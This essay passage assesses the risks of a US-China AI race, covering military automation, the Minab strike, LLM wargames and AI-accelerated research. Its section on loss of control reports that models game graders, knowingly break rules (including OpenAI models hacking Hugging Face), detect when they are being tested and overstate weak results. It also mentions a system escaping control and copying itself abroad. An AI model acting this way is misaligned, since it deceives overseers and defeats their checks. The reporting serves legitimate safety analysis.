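A lack of disasters is also weak evidence of safety. Epoch AI mentions sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. But if catastrophic attacks came at random, once every five years on average, there would still be an 88 percent chance of getting through any given eight months without one. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, eight months without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 4.5 a year, which nobody was predicting.

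A lack of attacks can also mean that attackers are waiting. A state that had prepared to sabotage its rival's power grid would save the attack for a war, and until then the grid would look the same as one that had never been breached. Patch installation times, near misses and the results of authorised break-ins at real organisations are better evidence of the danger. If an assessor's estimate falls month after month while vital services take as long as ever to install patches, the assessor is probably treating a lucky period without attacks as evidence of safety.

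## Estimating the danger from military systems that act faster than people

The victim of a cyberattack usually has days to work out what happened before responding, but the crew of a ship under missile attack may have less than a minute. So since 1980, American warships have carried a gun that can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. AI is now bringing machine speed to tasks that used to take people hours, such as choosing bombing targets.

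### Weapons, advice and nuclear command

News coverage of "military AI" tends to mix up weapons that select their own targets, software that advises commanders, and automation in nuclear warning and command. An autonomous weapon that makes a mistake can kill people within seconds. Bad advice does no harm until an officer acts on it. A false nuclear warning could start a nuclear war.

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. The Pentagon permits such weapons, but its directive, revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean that a person decides where and when the weapon may operate. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years to counter China's advantage in numbers. According to press accounts, the Pentagon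 had received hundreds by the deadline.

China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that nobody can stop once started, which few armies would want. At a parade in September 2025 it displayed uncrewed aircraft and large undersea drones. Outsiders can't tell from a parade how much these machines do on their own, so they know far more about the hardware than about the rules in its software.

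*Decision-support* software gathers information and proposes what to do. The main American system is Maven, made by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer as saying that, in the 2026 war with Iran, Maven combined radar signals, images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, found the best-placed unit to strike each target and drafted plans of attack. Maven cuts planning time from hours or days to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

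Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek's AI to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. These are the researchers' figures for their own system. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record to compare with Maven's.

In nuclear command, computers already process data from the satellites and radars that watch for missile launches. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon says China is building the means to launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's missiles land, which would give Chinese leaders only minutes to judge whether an alarm was real. There is no public evidence that either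 country lets software decide to launch, and both governments endorsed human control in Lima in 2024 and Shenzhen in 2026. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system built to retaliate even if the leadership was dead, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. By most accounts, the Soviet system still left the last step to officers in a bunker.

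### How two obedient machines could start a fight

Suppose American and Chinese forces are patrolling near Taiwan, and each side's software follows rules that its commanders consider defensive.

1. An American drone flies closer to a Chinese ship to identify it.
2. The ship's software classifies the approach as a possible attack, aims its targeting radar at the drone and starts jamming.
3. The American software classifies radar and jamming together as preparation to fire, and calls in more drones.
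4. The Chinese software counts the new arrivals, predicts a mass attack and shoots down the nearest one.
5. The American drones' rules allow them to fire at whatever fired on them, so they do.

Every machine has worked correctly and followed its rules. The sequence takes ten seconds, at two seconds per step. In each side's records, the other side made the first hostile move.

Now suppose the two leaders need 30 minutes to get some idea of what happened, bring in interpreters and start a call. Thirty minutes may be optimistic. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

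| Time each reaction takes | Reactions in 30 minutes |
| --- | --- |
| 2 seconds (machines respond to each other) | 900 |
| 30 seconds (an officer approves each response) | 60 |
| 5 minutes (staff check the facts first) | 6 |

Whether each reaction is stronger than the last affects the danger more than the number of reactions does, because drones run out of ammunition and many reactions are minor. Two pricing programs escalated this way on Amazon, where in 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed a book about flies on sale for $23.7 million. One seller's program set its price at 1.27 times a rival's, while the rival's program set its price at 0.998 times the first seller's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent, and neither seller had noticed.

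The same arithmetic applies to force. If one side responds with 1.2 times the force it meets and the other with 0.9 times, each round multiplies the force by 1.08. The force then doubles in nine rounds, which last 36 seconds if each side takes two seconds to react. If the second side responds with only 0.8 times the force it meets, each round multiplies the force by 0.96 and the fighting dies out.

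An assessor should therefore ask whether the rules let a machine respond with more force than was used against it, and whether they make it stop after a set number of reactions. If the machines had to stop after two reactions and wait for a five-minute check before each additional one, only seven reactions would fit into the half hour instead of 900. But such a limit reassures a rival only if the rival knows about it, and armies keep such rules secret.

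### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. Within 24 hours the attackers had used Maven to help hit more than 1,000 targets, and within a month they had hit 13,000. According to Particle News, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said publicly that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans approved the strikes. Cooper said in May that the Pentagon's investigation was "coming to an end", but the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings by late November.

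Most of what is known about the cause of the school strike in Iran comes from anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that investigators thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Staff are supposed to check old targeting data against newer images, according to the Oman Observer's reprint of that report, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* say that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war.

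In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased internal review that blamed the strike on old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and excessive reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report, but AI is the only cause its headline mentions. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

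The companies' statements add little. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, but it has an obvious interest in saying so. The New York Times reports that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. His answer suggests that a company may be unable to see what the military does with its model, in which case its safety promises can't cover that use.

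While defending Elon Musk's data centre in a lawsuit, the US government told the court that it had used Grok, an AI model from Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*). The government therefore had a reason to stress how useful Grok was.

This kind of error can happen without AI. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had picked the wrong building, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at an old address. In Minab, AI probably sped up the targeting. Planners who could produce 1,000 targets in a day had a strong reason not to stop and check each one.

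### When human approval isn't oversight

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needs two hours to compare old and new satellite images of each target, checking them all takes 2,000 hours, or 250 analysts each working an eight-hour shift. This may overstate the time pressure on the day of the strikes, since an army at war mostly strikes targets it listed long before. In that case, the army had time to check the targets earlier and chose not to.

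Approval also adds little if the reviewer sees only the data the software used. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 proposed targets are mistakes. A reviewer with fresh images might catch eight of them, while a reviewer who rereads the same outdated record might catch one. An army could truthfully say that a human approved every strike under either procedure. In Minab, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, but Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

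Better recognition software wouldn't have solved this. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The software has probably improved since, but even if it recognised every building, it could still pass on a wrong label from a database.

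The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was a useful reviewer because he had a reason for doubt that the warning system did not take into account, and he was willing to act on it. In September 1983 his computers reported five American missiles on their way. Petrov judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more.

An army can test whether its reviewers do the same by adding known mistakes, such as schools labelled as barracks, to the target lists for an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Cohen's sources said that by early July Central Command hadn't ordered the usual full intelligence review of the Minab strike and had let only a handful of officers see what its investigators learned. One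 official replied that the independent investigation had replaced the review. Either way, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran couldn't learn from the investigators' interviews.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

Another mistake in the same war involved China directly. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at a special operations command had used AI to identify the cargo, and the answer was entirely false. According to Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, the military had deployed aircraft and was preparing to board the ship before anyone discovered the error.

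One source said the report "almost started a war". That is probably an overstatement, and the account depends on four anonymous sources. In 1993 the US Navy tracked a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, for weeks because American intelligence wrongly believed it was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found nothing, and China was furious, but no fighting followed. In 2026, however, the region was at war, and American forces were already preparing to board.

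A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't have prevented the incident, because it involved none. A rule that humans must make the decisions wouldn't have prevented it either, because humans were making them. A phone call to Beijing might have helped, since the ship's owners presumably knew what was on board, although the Americans might not have believed them.

### What simulated crises show

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five language models play all eight imaginary countries in a 14-turn simulation. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes even when the scenario began peacefully, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Companies have long since replaced those models.

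*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared AI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes the result by saying the models were significantly more aggressive. *Human vs. Machine* also found considerable agreement between people and models at a general level, but differences in particular actions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the models' actions, which is a good reason not to use models as stand-ins for real leaders.

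In Payne's own, more elaborate experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly and simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a harsher one to simulate an accident, and only the player whose action had been replaced was told.

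Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Counting each side of each game separately, the models used them in 32 of 42 cases. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and no other model did. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. Payne explains this in the main text but writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, so a reader who relied on the footnotes would count three deliberate nuclear wars instead of one.

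GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, an army that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and might then have used it in a crisis with a deadline.

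These percentages should not be read as forecasts. Each model played a side only 14 times, so Claude's record of no all-out wars is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 percent. Payne's games had no human players for comparison, and they had winners and no real deaths. They also gave the models an authority that, as far as anyone knows, no government has given to software. The games do show the kind of advice a model may give if someone asks it for options in a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark (2026)* extends such tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. A more useful test would give one group of officers an AI adviser and another group none, then compare their decisions.

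### The fear of being slower

The security dilemma pushes militaries to match a rival's speed, and sometimes they have little choice. If a missile will hit a ship in 45 seconds and an officer needs 60 seconds to approve the defence, the navy must let the software fire or lose the ship. Jamming also creates pressure to automate, because a drone that needs permission to shoot can't fire once it loses its radio link. A government that fears that an attack could kill its leaders before they respond has a reason to prepare automatic retaliation.

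Talk about speed adds to the pressure. In March 2026 Cooper said that AI helped American leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". A Chinese planner who read this would have to consider that Chinese officers might react too late.

But speed is easy to overrate. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in November. A day's delay in a bombing campaign usually does much less harm than a 30-second delay in missile defence, which can be fatal. A state can therefore allow far more human checking in a bombing campaign than its fear of falling behind suggests.

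Rivalry with China also explains only part of the trend. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video from the fight against Islamic State, and it would probably want faster targeting even if China had no AI. Replicator is better evidence that the race has an effect, because the Pentagon justified it by pointing to China.

There are serious reasons to think automation could make war less likely. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed they were under attack and reported that the plane was descending. Software doesn't misread data out of panic. A program that compared satellite images might also have detected the new wall in Minab. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva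 World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

Rendall and colleagues accept that delegating to AI could lead to more rational decisions, but they worry that AI could also miss things people grasp intuitively and that an enemy could manipulate it. Automated systems have made fatal mistakes before. In 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British fighter for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

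These cases suggest that automation is safest when it is used to raise doubts. A mistaken warning to wait may cause the army to miss a target, which is usually less serious than the deaths that a mistaken recommendation to fire may cause. During a real attack, however, waiting can also be fatal. Treating all military AI as dangerous would mean counting Central Command's new checks as an added risk, even though they may prevent another mistake like the one at Minab.

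The calculation used for cyber intrusions also works for military encounters between the United States and China. It multiplies the number of close encounters a year by the chance that a machine misreads one, the chance that shooting then starts before a person steps in, and the chance that the fighting spreads. The number of encounters is roughly known, because the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft by Chinese aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023. Exercises can test the chances of a misreading and of shooting starting before a person steps in.

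The chance that fighting spreads is the hardest to estimate. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane and the Chinese pilot died. China held the American crew for 11 days while diplomats settled the matter. Incidents between the two countries have ended peacefully for decades, but the people involved had hours or days to think. An assessor who applies that record to machines that respond in two seconds is assuming that speed makes no difference.

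## Estimating the effect of AI that speeds up AI research

Military automation cuts single decisions from minutes to seconds, while AI that helps with AI research could shorten the time between generations of frontier models. The country where this happened first would also get better cyber tools and targeting software sooner. An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI improves the research that produces better AI. Experts disagree about whether one will happen, and few other questions affect estimates of the race's danger as much.

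### What AI speeds up and what it doesn't

Building a better model takes code, experiments and judgement. Engineers write the software that trains the model. Researchers test ideas, often by training small models that differ in one respect. Somebody also has to think of the ideas, decide which are worth testing and notice when one has failed.

AI has advanced furthest in coding. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the longest tasks that models can complete at least half the time, judged by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by spring 2026. But code that passes a test isn't always useful. METR's *Notes* page reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic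 checks.

AI can also launch and monitor experiments, but each experiment still needs chips, and faster thinking doesn't shorten a month-long training run. Some experiments suit automation very well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model design. Many of the data improvements came from filtering text in a new way and checking whether the model got better, which an automated researcher could do continuously. The result may not carry over to large models, which are less sensitive to bad data.

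Judgement is the hardest of the three to automate, and as AI speeds up other work, the tasks it can't do soon limit the speed of the whole project. If coding takes 60 percent of a project's time and AI does it 100 times as fast, the project still takes 40.6 percent as long as before, so it runs about 2.5 times as fast. A company's statement that AI writes most of its code is therefore a poor measure of how much AI speeds up its research. A list published by Epoch AI is more useful. It covers over sixty tasks in a frontier company's research and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. An assessor can use such a list to find the tasks that still limit the speed of research.

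### When the feedback grows and when it fades

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Models improve through larger training runs and through better methods. AI research assistants mainly speed up the methods, so these must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of chips doesn't change, finding them three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research is faster. Cotra roughly estimates that doubling progress takes ten times the labour, close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff informally report.

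By Cotra's reasoning, if researchers become ten times as productive, AI advances only twice as fast. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a reported speedup measures code, labour, methods or the models themselves.

Whether the acceleration continues depends on a loop. Better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether this loop is strong enough to speed up over time with a fixed number of chips. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in models adds 3 percent to research labour, that 1 percent more labour adds 0.5 percent to effective effort, and that 1 percent more effort, counting everything done so far, improves models by 0.8 percent. (The figures are invented.) Multiplying them gives the strength of the loop:

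*3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2*

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress keeps accelerating. If chips are so scarce that 1 percent more labour adds only 0.3 percent to effort, the product is 0.72, so each improvement leads to a smaller one and growth slows unless someone adds more chips or people.

Davidson thinks recent evidence shows that better models increase labour much more than expected. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress without running short of compute, the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks must be wrong. But compute could still become the limit a little later, as Davidson also says.

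### How six months become eighteen

Suppose one country is six months ahead and its research now runs three times as fast as its rival's. In the next six months it makes 18 months of progress, measured at the rival's pace, while the rival makes six:

*6 + 18 − 6 = 18*

Its lead has tripled. The table shows what happens to that lead under less generous assumptions.

| Assumption | Lead after six months |
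| --- | --- |
| The leader's research runs three times as fast | 18 months |
| The same, but the rival's research doubles in speed | 12 months |
| Only the leader's researchers speed up, and they get no extra chips for experiments | 10.4 months |
| As in the previous row, and half of all progress comes from larger training runs, which grow no faster than before | 8.2 months |
| The leader's research runs three times as fast, but the rival obtains every advance three months later | 9 months |
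| The leader's research runs three times as fast, but the rival steals its newest model and methods at the end | 0 months |

The two rows about compute use Cotra's assumption that labour and computing power matter equally, so tripling labour multiplies discoveries by the square root of three, or about 1.7. The row on copying follows from the leader making nine months of progress in three months. If the leader faces both compute limits and the rival copies with a three-month delay, the lead ends at about four months, shorter than at the start.

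Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if an American company soon trained an AI better than the best human AI researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Stealing the recipe alone would remove much of the benefit of having discovered it first. But theft wouldn't keep the two countries level for long, because automated researchers need chips to run on and China has far fewer good ones.

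The example's most generous assumption is that the rival does not increase its use of AI. Chinese companies also use AI to write code and design models, so the ratio between the two countries' research speeds is probably well below the speed-up inside the leading American company.

The lead of 18 months is easy to misread because it is measured at the old pace of research. After six months, the rival reaches the level at which the leader's research sped up. If the rival's research then triples in speed too, it can make those 18 months of progress in six. The leader could therefore stop for only six months before losing first place, the same as at the beginning. A report that gives a lead in months should state whether it is measured at the old pace or the new one.

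### Evidence of acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best inside look at a leading AI company so far. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal test results and data on staffing and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

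The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, including, as Cotra notes, their reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI, which makes it hard to rule out another explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 could be the same effect occurring later. METR's researchers partly agree, since they think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

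Other evidence comes from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

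The sevenfold figure is so high in large part because progress in the earlier years was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, but hardly better on this measure. Most of the progress between the two models came from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also used only a small sample of code.

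Another pseudonymous writer, gw (2026), offers a mundane explanation for the break in *gw's Shortform*. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used computing power it already had. The curve would look the same if AI had done the research. Broader capability indices don't show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a later METR note. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

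The loss data are therefore good evidence that one stage of training improved quickly at one company, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement. The Anthropic assessment addresses the cause directly, but outsiders can't check much of it.

### Where the agents failed

AI agents do well at research that a program can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which agents outperformed human experts at optimising small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. But much AI research has no fixed score to improve. Researchers also have to choose which hypotheses to test, decide what evidence would settle a question and recognise when to start again.

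To test agents on that kind of work, Kirgis and colleagues gave them the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credits for experiments. The papers' human authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

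The agents' ideas were often good, sometimes close to those of the human authors. But the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They asked for dozens of AI reviews of their drafts, none of which was an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

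Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Two of the researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are well-known sceptics about explosive progress, as they acknowledge in their essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). But they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. The study's main tests used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer among the best models.

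These failures are consistent with METR's findings. At Anthropic, people supply the judgement and AI does much of the rest, whereas Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without people. An agent that can't run a project may still greatly speed up someone who can. Together, the two studies suggest that AI is accelerating research but can't yet replace researchers, with the last steps to full automation still unsolved.

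### When full automation might come

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no people than the world's best people and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

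Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson now thinks that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed, and that an intelligence explosion is more likely but far from inevitable. In February Thomas Kwa of METR described a simple model that predicts 99 percent automation of AI research around 2032. The latest date, 2047, comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite. The survey's estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by then. Many experts now expect AI to reach that level much sooner.

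These dates are for different events, so averaging them would be meaningless. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher years before robots and AI do every job. It is better to do the assessment twice, first assuming automated research arrives in 2027 and then assuming it arrives in the late 2030s, and see which recommendations hold in both cases.

The early forecasts also share evidence. Lifland and colleagues name the METR assessment as their biggest single reason for changing their minds, and Cotra and Davidson were responding to the same document. Most of the evidence behind these three alarming articles is therefore one partly redacted study of one company, so they are not three independent confirmations. To their credit, Lifland and colleagues report that their previous forecasts, less than three months old, had put the chance of the acceleration they now infer at under 4 percent.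 Forecasts that needed such a large revision in November could need another, in either direction.

### How the prospect changes the race

If both governments believe that AI will soon speed up AI research, a lead of a few months starts to look permanent. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, that this expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states are also less willing to pause when the winner takes more.

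Expecting a decisive advantage could do harm even if the expectation is wrong, because a government that feared a rival would gain one might even go to war to prevent it. Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States become better able to withstand a rival's sudden advances, whoever reaches AGI first. If that worked, being second would be less frightening, but it wouldn't help much against an AI that nobody controlled.

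Secrecy is also increasing. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Most of Anthropic's close competitors are American, so rivalry with China only partly explains the redaction, but it also leaves the Chinese government with less information. Pachocki, however, published OpenAI's loss data even though it would help competitors, because he thought shared safety standards were more urgent. As companies do more of their research with unreleased models, each government will learn less from public test scores about how far ahead the other country is.

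Faster research also leaves less time for safety work. Suppose a company releases a new generation of models every 12 months and spends three of those months testing it. If a generation took only four months, the same tests would fill three quarters of that time, and a company that still spent a quarter of the schedule on testing would have one month. AI can help with the tests, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were good at engineering and poor at judging whether a conclusion followed from the evidence. Deciding whether a model is safe takes a lot of that judgement. A company that waits for people to check its AI's research also moves more slowly than one that doesn't, and Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* warns that the rewards of automating first give companies strong incentives to take people out of the research process.

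### Why both countries could lose control

Developers train models partly by rewarding them for answers that a grader scores highly, so a model may learn to please the grader rather than do the task well. Rendall and colleagues note that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward, and that some have knowingly broken rules to get it. Their evidence includes METR's and OpenAI's reports on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face.

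Tests meant to catch such problems are less informative if the model detects that it is being tested. A study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, described on METR's Notes page, found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because something in the set-up looks fake.

These two findings make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though neither shows that models seek power or behave worse when they don't detect a test. This uncertainty matters more once AI does AI research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested presented weak negative results as real findings, perhaps only through poor judgement. A model pursuing a high score might overstate how well a safety method works. If a company then used that method to train the next model, the mistake could pass from one generation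 to the next faster than people could find it.

Such a failure would spread beyond the country where it began. A system that had escaped its developers' control could copy itself to computers abroad. If China had stolen an American training recipe, it would also have acquired the recipe's flaws. But American companies would try to automate their research even if China had no AI industry, so the rivalry adds only the risk that comes from haste, secrecy and lost cooperation.

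### Can a lead buy time for safety?

In *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used the danger of losing control as a reason to race. He argued, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra safety work during the intelligence explosion, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. It would not have this option without a lead. In most models of the race, a leader becomes more cautious as its lead grows, which supports part of his argument.

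The main reply is that a leader who fears being overtaken won't use the lead for safety. If American officials think they are six months ahead but could be wrong by four, they can count on only two months, and perhaps none if they suspect theft. In the example where AI triples research speed, each month they pause also gives up three months of progress at the old pace. Using the lead would therefore seem to sacrifice the most progress when the lead would be most useful for safety.

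The lead is also split among several companies. If one American company is six months ahead of China but only a few weeks ahead of another American company, it can't stop for long without losing first place at home. The government would probably have to make its competitors stop too, and Washington has rejected a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would treat safety as an important goal. They also note that Aschenbrenner assumes China wouldn't attack before the American project was finished or resist the terms offered afterwards.

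Leading developers do sometimes give up a little of their lead. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, citing security and alignment, even though rivals were close behind. This is evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible, but the delay allows for much less extra work than Aschenbrenner had in mind.

Racing to build a lead can also use up the time the lead is supposed to provide. If a country gains three months on its rival by skipping four months of safety work, and later pauses for three months to do the skipped work, it ends up with one month less safety work than if it had never hurried. An assessment that counts on a lead to make AI safer should specify who has agreed to pause, for how long, and how they would know that the rival was still behind.

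## Judging new weapons and the risk of an attack to prevent them

AI that speeds up research in general will also speed up weapons research. In biology, the worry is that small groups could soon do what only states could do before. In nuclear strategy, the worry is that one state could learn to disarm another, or that a state could start a war because it feared being disarmed. The biological danger is easier to study because researchers can test what people can do with a model's help.

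### How far AI helps with biological weapons

These tests usually measure *uplift*, the difference between what people achieve with an AI model and what they achieve with the internet alone. For non-experts, the results depend heavily on whether the task is written or done in a laboratory. In a trial Anthropic described in May 2025, people using Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people without it. That summer, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of harmless laboratory tasks that require related skills. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without. However, the AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, and so few people in either group completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

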